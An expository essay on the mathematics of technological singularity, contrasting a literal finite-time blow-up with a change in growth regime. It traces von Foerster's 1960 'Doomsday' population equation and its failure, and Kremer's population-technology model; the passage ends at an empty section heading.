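# The technological singularity: a literal date or a change in how growth works

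## What a singularity is in an equation and in the world

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point or period when technological change, usually through machines more intelligent than people, becomes so fast that human life afterwards is very little like life before. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* cites an early example from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published his recollection of a talk with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The word comes from mathematics. A function has a singularity where it stops having an ordinary value, as 1/x does at x = 0.

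People who use the term make one of two claims, and often switch between them. The literal claim is that on some date a quantity (population, output, machine intelligence) becomes infinite, or that reality has no description past that date. The other claim is that the rule by which the quantity grows will change, so forecasts made with the old rule will be wrong. A rule can change gradually over decades, in which case the change has no exact date.

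### The growth law and its date

A growth law is an equation that gives how fast a quantity grows, given its present size. The one that turns up all over this literature is

dX/dt = aX^(1+ε)

where X is the quantity, a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and ε is the feedback exponent, which sets how strongly the size of X raises its own growth rate. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, g = aX^ε, and this form is easier to think with. (The letters vary. Sandberg writes φ for the whole exponent 1+ε, while the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who apply the same law to an AI that improves itself, write φ for ε alone.)

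To solve the equation, collect the X's on one side, as X^−(1+ε) dX = a dt, and integrate. Starting from a size X₀ and a growth rate g₀, and for any ε other than zero, the result is

X(t) = X₀(1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

When ε = 0, the growth rate is the constant a, regardless of the size of X. The solution, X₀e^(at), is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. X becomes very large but is finite on every date.

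When ε is below zero, X's percentage growth rate falls as X gets bigger, but X has no ceiling. If ε = −1, X gains the same amount every year and the solution is a straight line. The odd feature is in the past, where the solution reaches zero at a finite date.

With ε above zero, the percentage rate rises with size. This is hyperbolic growth, and the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero when t reaches 1/(εg₀). There X becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up, and the date on which a fitted equation blows up is its critical time. So the time left is

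1/(ε × present growth rate)

For something that now grows at 2% a year, that gives the following.

| ε | First doubling | Second doubling | Time left to blow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 29.3 years | 20.7 years | 100 years |
| 0.1 | 33.5 years | 31.2 years | 500 years |
| 0 | 34.7 years | 34.7 years | no date |
| −1 | 50 years | 100 years | no date |

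With ε = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, 50 years in total.

A date is harder to read off data when ε = 0.1. The first doubling takes about a year less than under plain exponential growth, and after half a century the two curves differ by only 5 or 6%. Historical estimates of population or output are often less accurate than that. Yet only the ε = 0.1 curve has a critical time. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power, however small, is enough for a blow-up. Noisy data can't settle whether ε is exactly zero or slightly above it, and therefore can't settle whether there is a date at all.

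Even when ε is clearly positive, the date can be hard to estimate precisely. Johansen and Sornette fixed the critical time of world population at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and all three fits captured the acceleration in the later half of a two-thousand-year record. A later date fitted the recent centuries better and the early ones worse.

The critical time also depends on where the system starts, so the law alone doesn't determine a particular year. If ε = 1 and a plague halves X without altering the law, the growth rate halves too, and the time left goes from 50 years to 100.

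If dX/dt = f(X), the time X takes to grow from its present size to infinity is the integral of 1/f(X) over that range, so X blows up only if the integral is finite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses this test, called the Osgood condition, to state when a self-improving system cannot blow up. Some growth laws lie close to the border between blowing up and staying finite. If the percentage growth rate is 1 + log X, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), which is always finite. If the rate is 1 + (log X)², the solution is exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Sandberg gives both examples in his account of growth models by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a later discussion with Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil said that a power of X greater than 1 was hard to justify theoretically for the growth of knowledge, and that a logarithmic factor was easier to defend.

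All this is a reason to take the shape of a growth law more seriously than the date calculated from it. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, calls the usefulness of dates from such fits debatable. He considers the most solid result to be that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

### What happens at the critical time

The equation has no value at the critical time, and just after it the formula gives impossible results. With ε = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, X in year 51 is minus 50 times its starting size. No population or economy can do that, so the real quantity must leave the curve before the critical time. Either the equation stopped being accurate some time earlier, or a process it leaves out becomes dominant near the end.

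*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI that speeds up AI research, treats the critical time as a deadline before which something outside the model has to take over. Its author is unsure whether anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. The paper compares hyperbolic growth with exponential growth, which is often a good model for the start of a process that later runs into a limit. A hyperbolic model will probably fail sooner, though not necessarily at a lower level, since hyperbolic growth is so much faster.

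Sandberg reports a stricter argument from some growth theorists that a plausible law of knowledge must never give infinite knowledge at a finite future date or zero knowledge at a finite past one, so ε must be 0. He objects that this requires a very simple model to hold for all time. The argument rejects a law because of its behaviour in a limit where the law would no longer apply. The objection seems right, and it applies to negative ε as much as to positive.

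Johansen and Sornette, by contrast, take a blow-up in a fitted curve as the sign of a fundamental and abrupt change to come, even though they call singularities mathematical idealisations that do not occur in nature. A blow-up in the equation is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose growth follows dX/dt = aX²(1 − X/K), where K is some ceiling. While X is small compared with K, this is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, and anyone fitting the early data would calculate a critical time, but X would then level off at K. Johansen and Sornette accept that friction and the finite size of a system smooth the transition, but maintain that it still looks sharp on a scale of two thousand years. They may be right, but a sharp turn into a plateau would not amount to a transformation of the species.

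### A dripping tap

Some real systems go through a blow-up and continue afterwards, as a dripping tap does several times a minute.

Before a drop falls, it hangs from the tap by a neck of water. Surface tension squeezes the neck with a pressure inversely proportional to its radius. As the neck thins, the pressure rises and pushes water out faster, which thins the neck further. Sanjay (2026), in *Singularities in Soft Matter Systems*, derives the rate of thinning from what resists the squeeze. In a runny liquid such as water, inertia resists it, and the radius is proportional to the time left before the neck breaks, raised to the power 2/3. In a syrupy liquid, viscosity resists it, and the radius is directly proportional to the time left. Under both laws, the radius reaches zero in finite time, and the curvature of the surface, which is proportional to one over the radius, goes to infinity.

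Rewritten for the curvature, these are cases of the growth law above. Syrup has ε = 1 and water has ε = 1.5.

Nothing in the water from a tap actually becomes infinite. Sanjay uses "singularity" for the prediction of a theory that treats the liquid as continuous, at the point where the scale becomes too small for that theory to apply. Eggers, in *Hydrodynamic Singularities*, puts this point at thread diameters of 10 to 100 nanometres, where short-range forces between molecules come into play. Random thermal motion makes threads unstable somewhat earlier, at around a thousandth of a millimetre. With the usual values for water, the 2/3 law predicts a neck 100 nanometres across only a few billionths of a second before the critical time, so the equation works very well until just before it fails.

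The neck then breaks, leaving two separate bodies of water. New surfaces form at the broken ends and spring back, and the ordinary equations of fluid flow describe them again. Eggers calculated in *Theory of Drop Formation* that the molecular details of the break don't affect the later motion on any larger scale. The fast motion takes place in a small region around the pinch, which shrinks as the critical time approaches, while the liquid outside it barely moves. By the time molecules matter, they do so only in a minute volume, and the liquid outside determines what happens next, so the solution before the break has exactly one continuation after it.

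A little dissolved polymer changes how a drop breaks away from a tap. Sanjay describes how the long molecules stretch as the neck of liquid thins, until their tension halts the break and leaves a long-lived thread between tap and drop. Someone who timed only the early thinning could calculate a critical time, when the neck should break, for the liquid with and without polymer, but would be right only about the liquid without it.

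Physicists know this much about taps because they have a theory of the molecules as well as a theory of the flow. Nobody has the equivalent for world population or machine intelligence. There, a critical time is at best the latest date by which the fitted law must fail, and we can't infer from it what will replace that law.

### Singularity and horizon

Writers on technology borrow from black holes far more often than from taps, and they tend to merge two things that physicists keep apart.

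The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in spacetime. On the most widely accepted account, some path through spacetime ends after a finite time and cannot continue. Many physicists take this as a sign that general relativity fails there, much as Sanjay takes the zero radius of the neck as a sign that the theory describing it fails. Others think singularities may be real features of the world.

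A black hole's event horizon is separate from its singularity. It is the surface beyond which there is no return, even for light. A person falling through it notices nothing unusual and could not locate it by any local measurement. But distant observers receive her signals at longer and longer intervals, and the ones she sends from inside never reach them.

In the analogy with a black hole, the singularity corresponds to a critical time and the event horizon to a prediction horizon, the time beyond which a given observer's models stop giving useful forecasts. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the term, conflated the two from the start. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints a 1983 passage in which he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. But he meant that nobody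 can see past it, which is a property of the event horizon.

Infinite values and unpredictability can each occur without the other. Hyperbolic growth is predictable up to its critical time, since the formula gives X for every earlier date. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in alternate steps. For some supply and demand curves the steps become chaotic, so small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially and forecasts soon become worthless, although prices need not become infinite.

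A prediction horizon also depends on the forecaster. A better model moves it further into the future, and so does the passage of time, because next year's forecaster starts from next year's data. A critical time, by contrast, stays fixed as long as the growth law holds.

### Regime change

A regime change is a change in the form or parameters of a growth law, after which the old fit no longer predicts growth. It can happen in three ways, which are easier to tell apart on a plot of growth rate g against size X, with both on logarithmic scales. Under the growth law, log g = log a + ε log X, so the points fall on a straight line with slope ε and a height set by a.

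If the parameter a changes, the line shifts up or down and keeps its slope. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, cite the Industrial Revolution as a permanent increase in the growth rate, from near zero to something over 2% a year. (Whether world output really made a jump like that, or climbed a single sloping line, is a matter of dispute.)

If the exponent ε changes, the slope changes, and whether there is a critical time may change too. A thinning neck of liquid can go from ε = 1.5 to ε = 1 once it is narrow enough for viscosity to outweigh inertia, and it still has a critical time, though a different one. If ε instead falls from above zero to zero or below, there is no longer a critical time.

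The driver of growth can also change. X's growth rate then no longer depends on X, and the points move off the line for reasons the plot can't show. A population model by Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg summarises, includes such a change. While the population is small, technology advances faster the more people there are, but at large sizes its advance no longer depends on their number. The model has no singularity, but it does go through crises in which it shifts from one mode of growth to another, possibly in a very short time.

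Neither a drastic regime change nor accelerating growth requires an infinity. Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion and colleagues, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date, so there is no critical time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite critical time.

One model combines a blow-up with repeated regime changes. Sandberg describes a study of cities in which wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to population. Such a city grows toward a blow-up but runs short of resources, and it faces collapse unless an innovation loosens the constraint and lets a new period of growth begin. The larger the city, the sooner it needs another innovation. The intervals between innovations therefore shrink, and the dates of the innovations converge on a second finite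 date, separate from the original blow-up.

### What people have meant by the word

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the literature on the technological singularity and found nine meanings of the term. Compared with the growth law, these meanings differ a good deal in whether they imply a date.

| Meaning | Proponents Sandberg names | Does it imply a date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
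| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Only if the growth law blows up |
| Self-improving technology | Flake | Not without a growth law |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Only if ε stays above zero |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | It would happen at some time, but the definition gives no way to calculate when |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | No fixed date; it depends on the observer |
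| Phase transition to new forms of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | No |
| Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | Yes, as a latest date for the crisis |
| Inflexion point of an S-shaped curve | Modis | Yes, but nothing becomes infinite |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | Yes, the critical time |

Almost no one claims that a technological singularity would be a literal mathematical one. Sandberg finds one possible exception, Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. He complains that the word still leads people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Those critics have some excuse, because several of the models do reach infinity at a finite time, and Johansen and Sornette's abstract gives a critical time of 2052, plus or minus ten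 years.

Unlike the other meanings of singularity, the inflexion point marks the moment when growth begins to slow. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling K is steepest at K/2. Sandberg mentions an attempt by D. J. LePoire to fit such a curve to the history of physics, which put the centre, and so the singularity in this sense, at 1925.

An exponential curve can also give a date, even though it has no blow-up. It crosses any chosen level on a definite day. At 2% a year, a quantity reaches 100 times its present size after about 230 years and 1,000 times after about 345. The date depends entirely on the level chosen, because the curve has no special point.

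This matters for the other well-known classification, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He sorts singularity talk into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress follows smooth and typically exponential curves, and one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross key thresholds.
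- The Event Horizon, Vinge's school. Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything so far. In the strong version that future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a smarter mind would do, one would have to be as smart.
- The Intelligence Explosion, after the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines able to design better machines would improve at a rapidly rising pace. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process hits physical limits.

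Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the Event Horizon, which allows no such forecast, and the Intelligence Explosion, under which the trend would speed up.

Among the strong claims, only Accelerating Change's gives dates, and most of these come from exponential curves, which have no critical time. The Intelligence Explosion has the kind of feedback that might produce a critical time, but its strong claim is too imprecise to establish one. A chain reaction in which each improvement triggers more than one other grows only exponentially if every round takes the same time. It reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds also get shorter quickly enough.

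Other definitions are vaguer about time. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe "an event or phase" that may radically change civilization before the middle of the century, and Kurzweil, in Danaylov's collection, defines the singularity as "a future period". These definitions are more sensible than an infinity and much harder to refute, because a period has no exact date. A testable claim would specify the quantity, the growth law and the date. An equation published in 1960 gave all three, and its date was 13 November 2026.

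## The 1960 equation that put infinite population on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On 4 November 1960, he and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science* whose title included the date Friday, 13 November 2026. Directly under the title, they wrote that human population would approach infinity on that day "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

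### From fruit flies to coalitions

The derivation starts with a population that has unlimited food and no hazards. Each member has γ offspring a year and dies at a rate θ, which is one over the average life span. The difference, a = γ − θ, is the percentage growth rate, which the paper calls productivity. The population N then follows dN/dt = aN, so it grows exponentially if a is constant.

Models usually account for environmental limits by letting productivity fall as population rises, as in a = a₀ − a₁N. The result is the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at N = a₀/a₁, where productivity reaches zero. Von Foerster and his students accepted that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, which can do little but compete.

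They thought that people might be different because people communicate. In the terms of game theory, flies play a game with many players in which one's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links could act as a single player in a two-person game against nature. A larger population might then make a more versatile coalition, better at removing hazards and at improving living conditions. So the authors tentatively let productivity rise with numbers:

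a = a₀N^(1/k)

The equation for the population becomes dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), which is the growth law with a feedback exponent ε of 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the time left until the critical time t₀, and the constant K depends on a₀ and k. The authors named t₀ "doomsday" and τ "dooms-time".

The growth rate under this solution is k/τ. If k is close to 1, the population grows at about 1% a year with a century left and about 10% a year with ten years left. The doubling time is always about half the time left.

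None of this measures coalitions. Any process that makes the growth rate rise in proportion to population produces the same curve, so a good fit supports the curve but is only weak evidence for the mechanism. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, derives a near-identical equation from accumulated knowledge and technology. In his version, the stock of knowledge and technology grows in proportion to both its own size and the population, and the population's growth rate is proportional to that stock.

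*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) arrives at the hyperbola by yet another route, as an approximation. There productivity per person rises exponentially with population, and von Foerster's law appears when one keeps only the first term of the feedback. That step is legitimate only while the feedback is small, and it stops being small as the critical time approaches. (Restoring the missing terms doesn't help. The full law also blows up, and sooner.)

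### Twenty-four estimates

To test the assumption, the authors searched the literature for estimates of world population. They discarded those that seemed to copy one another and kept 24, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958, though a note adds that they left 1958 out of the calculations. They used world totals because migration and local fluctuations matter less there. Then they fitted the curve by least squares, which means choosing the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The results were:

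- critical time t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve (the root mean square) was about 7%.

With k this close to 1, the feedback exponent is about 1.01, and population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Productivity is then roughly proportional to population, although the authors had introduced it as a "weak" function of numbers. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, also found in his own analysis of population estimates that yearly increase depends on the square of the population.

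The paper's best evidence is that its equation fits two thousand years of population estimates with an error of 7%, but this close fit may partly depend on the estimates available in 1960. Using newer reconstructions, Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 and that a slower curve describes the centuries before. That curve gives about 190 million people for the year 1, while the 1960 equation gives about 95 million. If the newer estimates are better, the 1960 equation fitted one curve to two periods with different constants.

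Von Foerster and his colleagues also argued that the date was reliable. They claimed that, with the population evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the error in 1960 at about 10 years. They did not print the calculations. The errors shrink mostly because the predictions are made closer to the date. The error is about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for 1960.

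Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot added that their extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true if years are counted from the birth of Christ. But they plotted population against the time left until the critical date, with both on logarithmic scales. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the critical date is infinitely far away on that graph. The last 67 years take up more of the curve than all the earlier years, and the fit had no data for them.

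The ±5.50 years therefore describes how well the data fix the date if the curve is right. Later fits show how much more uncertain the date is once other choices are open:

- Yakovenko, using the years 1700 to 2000, gets a critical time of 2030.
- *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it near 2040, with data up to 2000. Its author noticed the hyperbola independently and then learned that von Hoerner had done so in the 1970s, and von Foerster before him.
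- *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial on the model, reports a reasonable fit by eye with a date of 2100 and k = 1.17.

Fits with a later date have a larger exponent, k. According to Yakovenko, Johansen and Sornette's fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050 had exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko thinks these departures from 1 are too small to establish a different law. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) cites published values of k from 0.7 to 1, a range wide enough to move the date by decades.

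### Friday the thirteenth

The error bar spans 11 years, from May 2021 to May 2032, so the data could not identify a particular year, let alone a day. Elsewhere, the article rounds its critical time to 2027.

Even the decimal date, 2026.87, doesn't quite match the day in the title. Taken as exact, it falls in the early afternoon of Saturday, 14 November, but if it is rounded, it could mean any day from 12 to 16 November, including Friday the 13th.

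13 November 2026 would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Yakovenko says the choice of day was a joke. The same technique gives equally exact days when applied to other data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) calculates that a fit to the world's economic output up to 1973 would have put an "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

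Several details could raise the suspicion that von Foerster engineered the whole result. A fitted date would fall within rounding distance of a given birthday only about one time in a hundred, and 2026 is the only year inside the error bar in which 13 November is a Friday. The authors chose which estimates to keep and left out 1958. The error bar is 1,100 times as wide as the last decimal place, so a very small change in the data could have moved the decimal to a convenient value.

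Against this, the paper reports an ordinary least-squares fit, and later fits to different data also give critical times in the 2030s and 2040s, so a date in roughly this period could have come from the data without being invented. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois Archives, reports changes to the wording but no sign of a doctored calculation. The original wording said humanity would "choke" to death on the appointed day, and the authors changed this to "be squeezed", which MacEachern finds clearer and funnier. He also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria.

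Most likely, the data put the critical time in the 2020s or early 2030s and von Foerster picked the day. It is impossible to tell from the published numbers whether he also adjusted the decimal, but doing so would not change the growth law.

### What the authors wanted

In 1960 people were arguing heatedly over whether to control population growth. Pessimists expected people to exhaust the planet's resources, while optimists expected food technology and industry to keep up with any number of people. Von Foerster and his students said the optimists were right, because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions. They assumed that technology would remain adequate for at least three more generations, and concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

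The equation is most naturally read as a reductio ad absurdum of the optimists' position. If food never runs short, as they expect, and the trend continues, the equation gives about 62 trillion people on the day before the critical time. Each would have a little over two square metres of land, including deserts and mountains.

Other passages are plainly jokes. The authors ran the curve backwards and put the first human being, a "hypothetical 'Adam'", about 200 billion years in the past, although the highest estimate they could cite for the age of the universe was 24 billion. They explained that the assumption that people communicate loses some of its meaning that far back. They gave no similar warning about the assumption of adequate technology, which has to hold for an infinite population at the other end of the curve.

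The article argues that a society that communicates this well need not wait for famine to stop its growth. It could build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", modeled on a thermostat. Holding the population constant at any level means bringing productivity, the gap between the birth and death rates, to zero, so that the birth rate equals one over the average life span. In 1960, according to the article, this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level, or a little above two children per family. It would be harder later, because the gap was widening.

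If people followed this advice, productivity would no longer rise with population, and the equation would stop applying. That would be a deliberate change in the growth law. So "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" recommended that readers make its forecast false, and the forecast was conditional, as the "if" under the title indicated.

Time (1960) reported this correctly, telling its readers that von Foerster "does not really believe" in an infinite population. It was less careful about the remedies, presenting heavy taxes on families with more than two children as a method he favoured. The original article only lists such taxes, along with emigration into space, among other people's suggestions. Two weeks after publication, Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left the condition out of its headline.

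It remains unclear how far the authors meant the article as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. MacEachern found one exchange of letters that suggests what von Foerster hoped for. A woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, wrote to him that women allowed to decide for themselves would soon solve the population problem. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept both letters until his death. MacEachern finds nothing in the published or unpublished writings to suggest that von Foerster favoured coercion, but doesn't claim that the letters settle the question.

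### Letters to *Science*

*Science* published the first batch of letters on 24 March 1961. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) filled about ten pages with letters and the authors' reply. Some letters in the journal called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as MacEachern recounts in an article republished by SciTechDaily (2026), and the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion.

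The replies carried three names, but von Foerster's papers show that he wrote them alone. *Science* sent him one letter that he mistook for a serious attack, and he submitted a withering answer. The journal told him at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and he had to rewrite his reply before publication.

The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* that June about population density and growth, and von Foerster and his students answered again. A further reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", appeared in April 1962. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists added people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. They also disagreed about how to handle the data.

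According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), critics also complained that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. This complaint is right. From about May 2025, the equation has the population doubling in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, which no food supply or coalition could make possible. The curve therefore had to fail at least a year and a half before its critical time, even if every assumption about technology held.

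Some people nevertheless took the equation at face value for decades. MacEachern found it in textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography from the 1960s to the 1980s. A witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason for using pesticides. It also came up in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, as evidence that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

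The physicist Keay, in *Future Of The Human Race*, presented the paper to New Zealand newspaper readers as a forecast of "standing room only". By 1966 the date was circulating without the equation. In a Reuters report carried in The Press' *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a scientist, Robert White-Stevens, said world population would reach 50 billion, or 10,000 people per square mile of land, on 13 November 2026. But the hyperbola reaches 50 billion in the spring of 2023, and on the land area von Foerster used, 50 billion people would be about 950 per square mile.

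### The equation against the count

In July 1975 *Science* published a note by James Serrin called "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in September 1987 another by Stuart Umpleby called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*, along with the original article and the replies. His 1987 title accurately describes the early decades, when the population was larger than the equation predicted.

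Population figures published in each period can be compared with the equation's predictions. The 1966 Reuters report put the current world population at 3.375 billion. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, Keyfitz (1977) wrote in September 1976 that it was just passing 4 billion. Moffett (1994) gave about 5.6 billion in the summer of 1994, and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gave 5.8 billion. Yakovenko's figure for 2023, from World Bank data, is 8.062 billion.

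| Date | Equation (billions) | Published figure (billions) | Population relative to equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1966 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 9% above |
| September 1976 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 8% above |
| Summer 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2% below |
| July 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 8% below |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 85% below |

The equation gives start-of-year world populations of 2.8 billion for 1960, 3.6 billion for 1975, 5.0 billion for 1990, 6.9 billion for 2000, 10.9 billion for 2010 and 26.6 billion for 2020.

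MacEachern says the equation did better than most demographers' projections until around 1993, when its predicted population crossed the actual one. That may be so, but the close agreement in the early 1990s makes the equation look more accurate than it was, because the two lines happened to cross then while rising at very different rates. Moffett reported that the population would double by 2035 at its then-current rate, which implies growth of about 1.7% a year, whereas the equation had it growing at 3.1%.

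This also explains why other writers date the failure differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the divergence had been evident since the late 1970s, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000. Between Keyfitz's figure and Moffett's, the population grew by an average of 1.9% a year, against 2.4% for the equation. For years the population was growing more slowly than the equation predicted but was still above the predicted total. After it fell below that total, the gap took a few more years to become obvious on a graph.

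So the equation was already failing to predict the growth rate, which is what the law describes, when Umpleby reported that population was ahead of the equation's forecast. The failure took longer to show up in population totals than in the growth rate.

### The date arrives

By autumn 2026 it was already clear that the forecast would fail, and the date became an occasion for explaining it. The Complexity Science Hub announced its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* for 12 and 13 November in Vienna, where von Foerster grew up. The organiser was Yakovenko, who had already moved the forecast date to 2030. The conference's subtitle referred to the sense and nonsense of end-of-the-world predictions, and its topics included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

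Newspapers also revived the story. IBTimes UK said the forecast was not a literal prediction of humanity's disappearance. Origo's Hungarian article *Két hét múlva világvége?* ("End of the world in two weeks?", 2026) reported that experts now worry more about a shrinking population. It also said that von Foerster expected the population to grow exponentially to infinity, but an exponential fit in 1960 would not have given a date when the population became infinite.

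The world had more than 8 billion people on Friday, 13 November 2026, whereas the equation gives 8 billion by about the start of 2004.

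## Why world population left the curve

The 1960 article assumed that a larger population grows faster because its members cooperate, but did not explain how cooperation leads to more births or fewer deaths. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied that explanation. His simple model produces the hyperbola, and a fuller version gives a reason for population growth to slow.

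### People, ideas and land

Any number of people can use an idea at once, so inventing a better plough costs the same whether ten farmers use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The level of technology, A, then grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population N:

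(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g is each person's productivity at research.

Because land, unlike ideas, is limited, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer models this as Y = AN^α, where Y is output, A is technology, N is population and α is below 1. At α = 2/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%. Income per person, AN^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises if technology stays the same.

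The remaining assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3, the exponent is 3. If technology improves by 1%, the land ends up feeding about 3% more people, all as poor as their ancestors. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate gN, so

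dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]N²

This is the growth law with a feedback exponent ε of 1, almost exactly the value that von Foerster and his students found. It depends on each invention improving technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, ε falls to α, which is about 2/3. Population still becomes infinite at a finite date, but takes 50% longer to do so from the same starting growth rate.

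Other assumptions also lead to N². *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives it by making births proportional to the number of possible pairs of people. This seems a much worse explanation than Kremer's, because births depend on actual couples, not all possible pairs. But population totals alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, so Kremer's mechanism needs other support.

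### Tests of the feedback

Kremer began by comparing 37 growth rates of world population, the earliest from a million years ago, with the size of the population at the time. Each additional billion people went with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. If technology had advanced independently of population, he would have found no relation. His slope implies a population of about 191 billion divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, close to the 179 billion of the 1960 fit. But the slope is less certain than this agreement suggests, because it more than doubled, to 1.11, when he used only eleven evenly spaced observations.

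Growth in individual centuries could be far from the line. In his data, population did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded, and it shrank in the fourteenth with the Black Death. It also did not grow from 1600 to 1650, during the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty. Each time, growth later returned to roughly the rate the line gives.

Population and its growth rate might still have risen together for some unrelated reason, so Kremer looked for regions that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the land routes between four regions: Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. For thousands of years, each had to rely on its own inventions. The test depends on this isolation. Kremer points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is rich because it can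 use ideas from everywhere.

Eurasia and Africa together have about twice the land area of the Americas, eleven times that of Australia and more than a thousand times that of Tasmania. More land means more people under almost any theory. Kremer's model also predicts more people per square kilometre in the larger regions, because their larger populations would have invented more ways to use the land. Kremer found that the larger regions did have faster technological change. He also concludes, in a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, that the societies that started with more people reached higher levels of technology and population density.

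This is better evidence for the mechanism than another well-fitting curve, but there are very few isolated regions to compare. They also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and a large landmass is likely to have more of these species. The test supports a link from population size to new ideas but doesn't show how strong that link is.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the other half of the feedback, the link from technology to population, by comparing countries before industrialisation. Better technology had led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones, as Malthus's assumption requires.

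### Which link broke

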